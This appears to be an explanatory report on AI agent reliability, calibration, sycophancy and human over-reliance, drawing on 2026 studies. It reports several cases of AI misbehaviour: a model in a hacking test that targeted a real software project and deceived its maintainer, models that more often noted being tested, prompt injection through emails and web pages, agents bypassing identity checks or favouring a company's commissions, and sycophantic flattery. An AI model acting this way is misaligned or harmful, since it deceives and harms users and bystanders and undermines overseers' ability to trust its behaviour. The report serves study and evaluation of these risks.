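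An agent needs to be more reliable if nobody checks its work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent which succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it acts alone. In *New Paper*, an informal account of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that in high-stakes autonomous work, the pattern of failures matters until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They concede that a straight-line projection of their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. Their data do not settle whether this expectation is right.

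### Consistency

An agent whose failures follow a pattern is easier to use safely than an equally accurate one that fails at random, so Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found four recurring concerns. A system should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with changed conditions (robustness), signal when it is likely to fail (predictability) and do limited harm when it does (safety). They broke these down into 12 metrics and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

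Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that need web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed the data format, or made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%.

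The central metric is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the final score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails at a task is predictable too.

Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. These scores are less impressive than they look, because with only five attempts, an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2 rather than zero.

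The other consistency metrics compare how an agent worked on each attempt. Across attempts, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and their costs varied. The order may not matter to a traveller, but it would matter to an auditor trying to reconstruct a disputed booking.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the requests lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.90. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a database's format changed, but they were more sensitive to wording, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent correctly books a flight for "Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when a colleague asks for "Friday AM". The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests for a related weakness with AA-Symmetry, which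 checks whether a model's decision stays the same when someone reorders or rewords the options.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Whether those gains are small depends partly on the scale. Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents on the tracker, overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, which cuts the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half. But the task failure rate falls by more than two-thirds, from 83% to 25%, so reliability does lag behind accuracy.

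A high overall score also doesn't mean that an agent is competent. One agent on the tracker scores 0.76 for reliability but completes only 27.6% of tasks, while another scores 0.73 and completes 52.8%. The evidence is limited because it includes only 26 airline tasks, each benchmark used a single software framework to turn the models into agents, and developers have since replaced the models with better ones.

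### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A newer test covers current models, though it asks them single questions rather than testing them as agents. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

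Single-try accuracy is the share of these answers that are correct. The stricter measure, here called consistent accuracy, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. For each question, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. They then multiply the results for the four questions. A single wrong answer among the 24 in a family lowers the model's score for that family from 1 to one third.

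| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the consistent measure. The gap between the first and last models in the table is under seven points, but it grows to over 29 points when the models have to be right every time.

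These results also show how much errors cluster in particular questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were independent, a single-try accuracy of 95.6% would give 16 correct answers in a row only 49% of the time, but the actual figure is 80.5%. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. A company could catch many of the occasional errors by running its agent twice and comparing the answers, but it would miss the consistent ones because the agent would repeat the mistake.

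Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistent accuracy from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. An agent that operates websites by looking at the screen may therefore still misread a calendar, even with more time to reason. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed. A booking agent with this weakness might book an ordinary return ticket when the user asked to fly into Paris and home from Lyon.

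Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use. The scores also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try accuracy, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly.

### Honesty about limits

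An agent that makes mistakes can still deserve trust if it indicates which of its answers are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each agent, after every task, how confident it was of success on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored the answers in three ways:

- **Calibration** here means the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. The metric sorts tasks into groups by confidence, averages the gaps between confidence and success, and subtracts the result from 1.
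- **Discrimination** is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.
- **The Brier score** combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

An example adapted from theirs shows why calibration is not enough. Two agents each get seven of ten bookings right. Agent A reports 70% confidence every time, while Agent B reports 95% for the seven successes and 30% for the three failures.

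| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which three bookings to check. Agent B's percentages are slightly off, but a user who checked every booking rated below 50% would find all the mistakes.

Real agents have become more like A than B. Calibration has improved markedly in recent models, but discrimination has barely improved on GAIA and has sometimes got worse. On Princeton's tracker, discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent completes 80% of tasks but scores 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying the tasks it got wrong.

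With factual questions, an agent can also decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they do not know. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which include those it declined. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum reasoning effort in November. The firm's late-October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

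GPT-6.2 Astra also answered the second-largest share of questions correctly, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A model can therefore know a lot and still be bad at indicating when it does not know an answer. In a hypothetical example, one model knows the answers to 60% of questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another knows 50% and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions and the second to 2%.

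A low guessing rate is not enough either, since a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. The right amount of guessing depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer about a refund rule does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, an agent should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The threshold could be far lower for a restaurant suggestion.

### Security and privacy

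An agent can complete a booking correctly but do something it should not have done in the process. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the passenger, so no harm results, but a thief who guessed a reference could gain access the same way.

Their safety metrics therefore count rule violations even when the agent completes the task. On τ-bench, the rules covered personal data, identity checks, unauthorised changes, correct payments and attempts to talk the agent out of company policy. Another AI model read the record of each attempt, noted violations and rated their severity. The safety score is 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation), where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

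The best agents on the tracker broke a rule in only 1% or 2% of tasks, most often by charging or refunding the wrong amount. But an average safety score can hide rare, severe violations. An agent that commits a minor violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.995, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 0.5% of tasks, though most travellers would prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any drop in safety as a separate warning.

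These tests cover an agent's ordinary mistakes but not deliberate attacks, which need a different kind of evidence. An information agent reads emails and web pages written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that text, hoping the agent will obey them. Norman's worry about the program that searched an address book applies more strongly to an agent that reads a whole mailbox, because anyone can send it an email.

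A low failure rate gives less protection against an attacker, who can choose the conditions and try repeatedly. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds a kind of message that works can also reuse it against every customer of the same agent.

The strongest protection therefore does not depend on the agent's judgement. In the transaction Travelport and Mastercard demonstrated, the agent never received the card number, so no hidden instruction could have made the agent reveal it. A company can similarly limit what an agent may read and send, though this makes the agent less useful.

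### Alignment with the user's interests

An agent could do well on every measure discussed so far and still work against its user. It might find fares accurately, give the same answer each time and protect the user's card number, but recommend the hotels that pay its owner the highest commission. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent, robust and calibrated agent may still pursue goals that its user does not share.

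In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues argue that trust in an assistant is justified only if it is both competent to do the task and aligned with its user, meaning that it acts in the user's interests. The two conditions are independent, and competence makes a lack of alignment worse, because a skilled agent is better at steering a traveller towards the wrong hotel without the traveller noticing.

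The more discretion an agent has, the more its alignment with the user matters. An agent that searches, compares and negotiates makes hundreds of choices on the user's behalf, and the user sees few of them. A calculator makes no such choices, so people can rely on it without asking whether it serves their interests. Testers can judge an agent's alignment from what it does, whether or not it has motives.

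Manzini and colleagues also apply the alignment condition to the developer. The company behind an agent decides what the agent optimises, how to use the data it collects, and when to replace the underlying model. Testing the agent alone does not show whether the company will keep it as good as it was.

An incident in July 2026 showed that a very capable agent can fail on alignment. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and targeted a real software project, using deception to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

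The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model did not attack less often. Yet when the institute asked it separately about such an attack, the model often said that the attack would be harmful. A model's answers about right and wrong are thus poor evidence of how it will act during a task.

The incident does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, given the model internet access and set it a task that involved attacking computers. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is encouraging, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. The replays alone don't show whether they behaved well because they are better aligned or because they recognised a test. Users of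 a booking agent have even less chance of finding out why it behaves well, which is one reason outside evaluators have begun to examine developers' models.

### When interests conflict

A trustworthy agent considers other people's interests as well as its user's. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to reserve rooms at five hotels and cancel four on the last free day. This suits the traveller, but it costs the hotels money and keeps rooms from other guests. An agent could go further and invent a bereavement to get a cheaper fare, but few people would call it trustworthy, even if its user was delighted.

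The company that runs the agent has interests too, and some of them are reasonable. A travel company may restrict its agent to travel questions or to hotels the company has contracts with. The hotel restriction becomes a problem when the agent presents the best of those hotels as the best in the city.

AI developers have published rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that built the application, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also generally gives businesses more authority than users. Businesses may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against its users. Claude should be honest and considerate towards people on the other side of a negotiation, without representing their interests.

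Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this code would presumably give up on booking a United flight if it knew that the airline barred it from doing so.

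The rankings mainly settle whose instructions an agent should follow, not whose interests it should serve. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, a travel company's instructions, which the traveller normally cannot read, usually outrank the traveller's own. The limit on what the company may order protects the traveller. The hardest cases fall just inside that limit. Telling the agent to lie about a price clearly crosses it, but telling it to list partner hotels first may not.

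Published rules also describe how a developer wants its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. Evaluators could check part of this by giving an agent the same request many times and changing only the commission that each hotel pays. If the agent recommended hotels more often when they paid higher commissions, it would be serving the company at the traveller's expense. Travellers cannot run this test because they do not control the commissions.

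## When do people rely on an agent too much or too little, and what corrects it?

Evaluators can measure an agent's error rate, but users have to decide each time whether to follow it. Making people more suspicious of the agent reduces over-reliance but tends to increase under-reliance, so a remedy that reduces one of these errors may still make decisions worse.

### Two error rates

The over-reliance rate is the share of the agent's wrong answers that the user follows. The under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. Suppose a traveller uses an agent to decide 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fare is refundable. The agent is right on 80 of them, and the traveller follows it on 72 of those 80 and on 16 of the 20 it gets wrong. The over-reliance rate is then 80% (16 of 20), and the under-reliance rate is 10% (8 of 80).

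The traveller accepted 16 of the agent's 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and rejected 8 of its 80 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 10%. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the traveller got 72 + 4 = 76 decisions right. The agent alone would have got 80 right.

If an agent is right with probability *p*, and users accept a share *o* of its wrong answers (over-reliance) and reject a share *u* of its right ones (under-reliance), joint accuracy is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). Users improve on the agent only if they catch more errors than they add, which requires (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) to be greater than *pu*. The more accurate the agent is, the more selective they have to be about overruling it. A traveller who rejects 10% of the right answers from an agent that is right 80% of the time has to catch more than 40% of its wrong ones.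 With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the same traveller would spoil 9.5 decisions in 100 and have only five errors to catch, so they would do better never to overrule it.

Joint accuracy can't replace the two rates, because this traveller could raise it to 80% by following every answer without thinking. Being more suspicious of every answer would not help either. If the traveller followed right and wrong answers each ten percentage points less often, over-reliance would fall to 70%, but under-reliance would rise to 20% and joint accuracy would drop to 70%. To do better than the agent, the traveller has to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

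### What the user would have decided alone

The two rates don't show whether the agent changed the traveller's mind. To find out, researchers usually record people's decisions both before and after the advice, as Logg and colleagues did. The traveller's 100 decisions might divide like this:

| Agent's answer | Traveller's first answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
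| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The traveller was right 70 times alone, so the agent helped, although the pair still did worse than the agent by itself. The traveller had already made the same mistake in ten of the 16 cases of over-reliance, so the agent caused only the other six.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes two measures that leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice, here 12/20 or 60%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people whose first answer was right keep it despite wrong advice, here 4/10 or 40%. A user with perfect judgement would score 100% on both.

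Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Ten measured relative AI reliance, which also captures cases where people reject good advice. When an experiment measures only over-reliance, people who distrust all of the AI's advice can appear to be relying on it appropriately. Most of the evidence also comes from people with no expertise in the task, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI.

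Experiments usually ask people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. This makes them think about the question, which is one of the remedies for over-reliance, so people who simply ask an assistant and read its reply may over-rely more than these experiments suggest.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems that tempt people towards a wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. According to Kyle Orland's article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this acceptance "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more,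 and among those who scored lower on reasoning ability or enjoyment of thinking.

Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even with advice that was usually wrong, chosen so that deferring to it could not be a sensible choice.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested conversations instead of single answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's answer.

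That conversation allows a direct estimate of both relative measures. Students who had been wrong switched to the right answer 76% of the time, which is the relative AI reliance. Students who had been right switched to the wrong answer 82% of the time, so relative self-reliance was only 18%. The two switching rates did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that students could tell good arguments from bad ones. The conditions favoured the model, because the student had felt unsure about the fifth question and the model had been told to persuade as effectively as possible.

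### Fluency and a human-like manner

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues found that discussions with an assistant were substantially more persuasive than a fixed message stating only which option the assistant thought correct. Some of this could be reasonable, because an argument gives people something to assess. But if people were assessing the arguments well, true claims should have persuaded them more than false ones, and in general they didn't. True claims were more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

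People followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may misplace trust in AI models because the models sound confident, but their experiments did not isolate the effect of confident wording. Flattering the participant was the strategy most strongly associated with success.

A warm, human-like style has a weaker effect. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI's verdict on their behaviour, written either in the style of a close friend or in a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not change how right people thought they were, but it did affect *moral trust*, a rating of qualities such as honesty and goodwill. The coefficients in the paper's 2025 preprint suggest that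 friendliness raised moral trust by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the AI disagreed with the person, and not at all when it agreed. A friendly manner may therefore make criticism easier to accept without making it more accurate.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they deserve it. A sycophantic booking agent might assure a traveller that 40 minutes is plenty of time to change planes because the traveller seems keen on the itinerary. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models for sycophancy using posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

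Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants read a verdict on an imagined conflict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that trust in the model's performance was also 8% higher, moral trust was 9% higher, and people were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. People called the two versions "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

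These figures compare a model that always sided with the user to one that always sided against them. Neither judged the case on its merits, so the experiment does not show how much trust an honest assistant would lose. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to testing this. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one had to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic.

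All four answered about 53% to 54% of general knowledge questions correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They differed greatly when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Average trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
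| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.26 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | Not significantly different from 4.26 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Not significantly different from 4.26 |

People trusted the version that best resisted pressure less than the ordinary one, and they trusted the version that resisted it worst about as much as the ordinary one. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, these differences in trust were unwarranted, because trust did not fall as the model became less capable. But the participants had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy, since they discussed matters of opinion. They may also have disliked the most resistant version's tone rather than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both.

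The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic. In one test with two possible answers, it matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while a neutral model would do so half the time. That sycophancy may explain why extra flattery did not increase trust. It also means that developers who train models on users' ratings risk rewarding agreement, as Cheng and colleagues warn.

### Unchecked use at work

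At work, people who rely on a wrong answer may pass it on to others. In a 47-country survey that the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

The survey shows that unchecked use is common outside the laboratory, but neither figure is an over-reliance rate. Leaving a correct answer unchecked does no harm, and an employee who has made one mistake in a thousand uses counts the same as one who makes a mistake every day. People who never check may also not know how many mistakes they have made.

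In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed how such mistakes happen. They gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions mentioned that the data did not record who had left. When someone simply handed over the task, the agent tended to invent the missing information from other columns and then use the same columns to predict it. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but its predictions were circular and meaningless.

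Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, but they finished less. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the work less demanding, but their results were no better. Because the study had only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The case still illustrates why over-reliance is hard to notice, since the flaw made the work look unusually successful.

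### Explanations

Many designers have hoped that giving reasons would help people judge AI advice. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. That correlation accounts for just under 4% of the variation in trust. It may not be entirely an effect of explanations, since people who already trust a system may also rate it as easier to understand.

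Even if explanations do raise trust, that would not show that they improve calibration, because the correlation ignores whether the system deserved more trust. Suppose an explanation persuades the traveller in the earlier example to follow 95% of the agent's answers, right or wrong. Under-reliance falls from 10% to 5%, but over-reliance rises from 80% to 95%. Accuracy rises slightly, from 76% to 77%, only because the agent is usually right. If the agent were usually wrong, the same explanation would lower accuracy. For this reason, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, excluded studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but ignored the system's actual ability.

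Experiments that measure reliance have mostly had disappointing results. According to Raees and Papangelis, two common kinds of explanation have no effect on appropriate reliance. One shows similar examples, and the other shows which features of a case influenced the AI. They add that researchers have often found that explanations increase over-reliance. In a study that Wischnewski and colleagues cite, people who could see more of a system's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

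Explanations that set out a deduction did improve reliance in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, plausibly because users can check each step, whereas a list of influential features gives them little to check. If an agent says a ticket is refundable because the fare is class Y and class Y is refundable, a traveller can look up both claims. But this works only if the explanation gives the real basis of the agent's answer, and Atf and Lewis cite research showing that an AI model's step-by-step reasoning may not.

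### Stated uncertainty

An agent could instead tell users how likely it is to be right. In principle this can reduce both error rates, but only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the agent in the example marks 25 of its 100 answers as doubtful. The traveller follows the other 75 and decides the 25 doubtful cases without the agent's help, getting 70% of them right whatever the agent suggested.

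| What the agent marks as doubtful | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 of its 20 errors and 10 right answers | 48% | 4% | 87.5% |
| 5 of its 20 errors and 20 right answers | 83% | 8% | 77.5% |

In the first row, the warnings are informative, and the traveller and agent together do better than the agent alone. In the second, the agent marks a quarter of its answers at random, and the traveller would do better to ignore the warnings. Real agents fall between the two. On Princeton's reliability tracker, the most accurate agent's confidence ratings were little better than chance at identifying its mistakes, so its warnings would be close to those in the second row.

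Users also have to act on the warnings. Raees and Papangelis report that showing an AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than a system's stated accuracy or confidence. This is sensible when people can observe a system's accuracy, but many users of information agents cannot.

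### Disclosed limitations and warnings

Ventura and colleagues tested whether a more general disclosure works better. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a score for the likelihood of cancer, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. Before starting, some participants received only basic information. Others saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones or both. A final group saw both kinds of example and also learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

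For each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with several measures of the AI's actual performance. The examples made almost no difference. Disclosing the limitation improved calibration compared with basic information, but only on some measures, and had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system.

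Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is less surprising given that they never learned which predictions were right. The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that what users experience matters more than what they learn beforehand. The 31% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the set of cases accounted for only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Much of the difference in calibration could therefore be because the AI's accuracy varied between sets while people's ratings stayed much the same.

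Participants rated the predictions but made no decisions, so the study gives neither error rate. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined people's judgements as well as their trust. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner above the conversation said nothing, said that the chatbot was AI, warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement can damage relationships and well-being.

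Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in performance by 0.11. But these warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they were or their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

The warnings' effects on trust and influence differ less than the title implies. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, only a little less than they reduced trust in performance, and the data are compatible with an effect as large as 0.20. Even that would probably be small compared with the effect of sycophancy, which moved the same belief by a full point on a seven-point scale in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. Such a warning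 also doesn't identify which replies are flattery, so if it did make users more sceptical, it would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### Source links

Users can check a particular answer by opening the link to its source. A traveller who opens a link to the airline's baggage rules can find out whether the agent read them correctly, then reject a wrong answer or accept a right one with better reason. In principle, links can therefore reduce both how often users accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. An unopened link only makes the answer look better researched, which would encourage the traveller to follow it whether or not it is right.

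The evidence that Atf and Lewis cite on this is inconclusive. In a study by Ayoub and colleagues, people's trust in a model's predictions depended on the source and evidence it gave, but the effect of adding them was uncertain. The result concerns trust, so it does not show whether people became less likely to rely on the model too much or too little. Sources can also be false, and Ma and colleagues note that work produced with AI routinely contains invented citations. A tool that checked whether the linked page exists and supports the claim would save the user some checking, but the user would then rely on that tool too.

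### Thinking first and learning the result

*Cognitive forcing* makes people engage with a question before they accept an answer, for example by hiding the AI's advice until they have given their own answer. Ventura and colleagues report that this reduces over-reliance and can improve how well the person and the AI perform together. Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the few remedies that improved appropriate reliance.

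The effect on under-reliance is less certain. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and the experiments by Logg and colleagues showed that people give too little weight to advice from anyone. Forcing would then prevent some right switches as well as some wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how accurate the user is. In the earlier example, the traveller was right 70% of the time alone and the agent 80%, so a prompt that only made the traveller less willing to switch would reduce accuracy.

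Forcing also takes effort from users, who are more willing to make it when a mistake would be serious. Raees and Papangelis contrast writing an email to one's boss with judging the mood of a tweet. A booking agent could show forcing prompts only for non-refundable purchases, since people may stop reading a prompt they see constantly.

Rewards and feedback can motivate people to check an agent's advice more carefully. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, but still failed to reject most of it. Incentives improved people's results more when they had accurate AI advice than when they had no AI, so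 the extra care doesn't seem to have made them reject much good advice. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which of them helped.

Jones and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, with no reliable difference between them. Feedback thus led people to rely less on the unhelpful model and more on the helpful one, which a general warning cannot do.

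Feedback about past answers still has limits. In the first experiment, after the model had been wrong four times out of four, 61% of students still switched to its answer in the final conversation. They had noticed its poor record and rated it as often incorrect. Feedback also helps people choose between agents more than it helps them judge an individual answer from an agent that is right half the time. Outside the laboratory, users often get feedback late or not at all.

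### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

All these measures assume that the agent's answer is either right or wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this assumption fails for many of the decisions people now bring to AI. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the path with a storm approaching. An AI system correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the answer was perfectly calibrated, but the length of the path was only part of the problem. It might have been wiser to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

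Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a *small-world* problem, people know the options and the possible outcomes, though not necessarily how likely each outcome is. In a *large-world* problem, they may not know all the options or outcomes, or even exactly what they want. Research on trust began with operators of automated plants, who mostly faced small-world problems, whereas someone asking an assistant whether to change career faces a large-world one.

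Calibrating reliance on an agent is difficult under uncertainty for three reasons. There may be no correct answer to compare the advice with. Talking to the agent can change what the user wants, so the standard for judging the advice may shift. Calibration also assumes that the question is settled and the user only has to decide whether to accept the answer. Benk and Sokol see delegating to an AI as only one way of dealing with uncertainty, alongside others such as following a rule or taking small steps that are easy to reverse. They would rather have AI systems help people work out their goals, their options and how to decide.

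One reply is to keep the idea of calibration but define it more carefully. Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) define good reliance by comparison with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows the value of each outcome. Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2025) add that unless an experiment specifies that information and those values, researchers can describe what people did but have no firm basis for calling it a mistake. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has defined the problem, which is the hard part of a large-world decision.

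Measuring over-reliance requires a correct answer to compare the advice against, so nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate for advice on whether to spend a year abroad. Cheng and colleagues faced a similar problem with personal conflicts, and in their first two experiments they used the opinion of an online forum instead.

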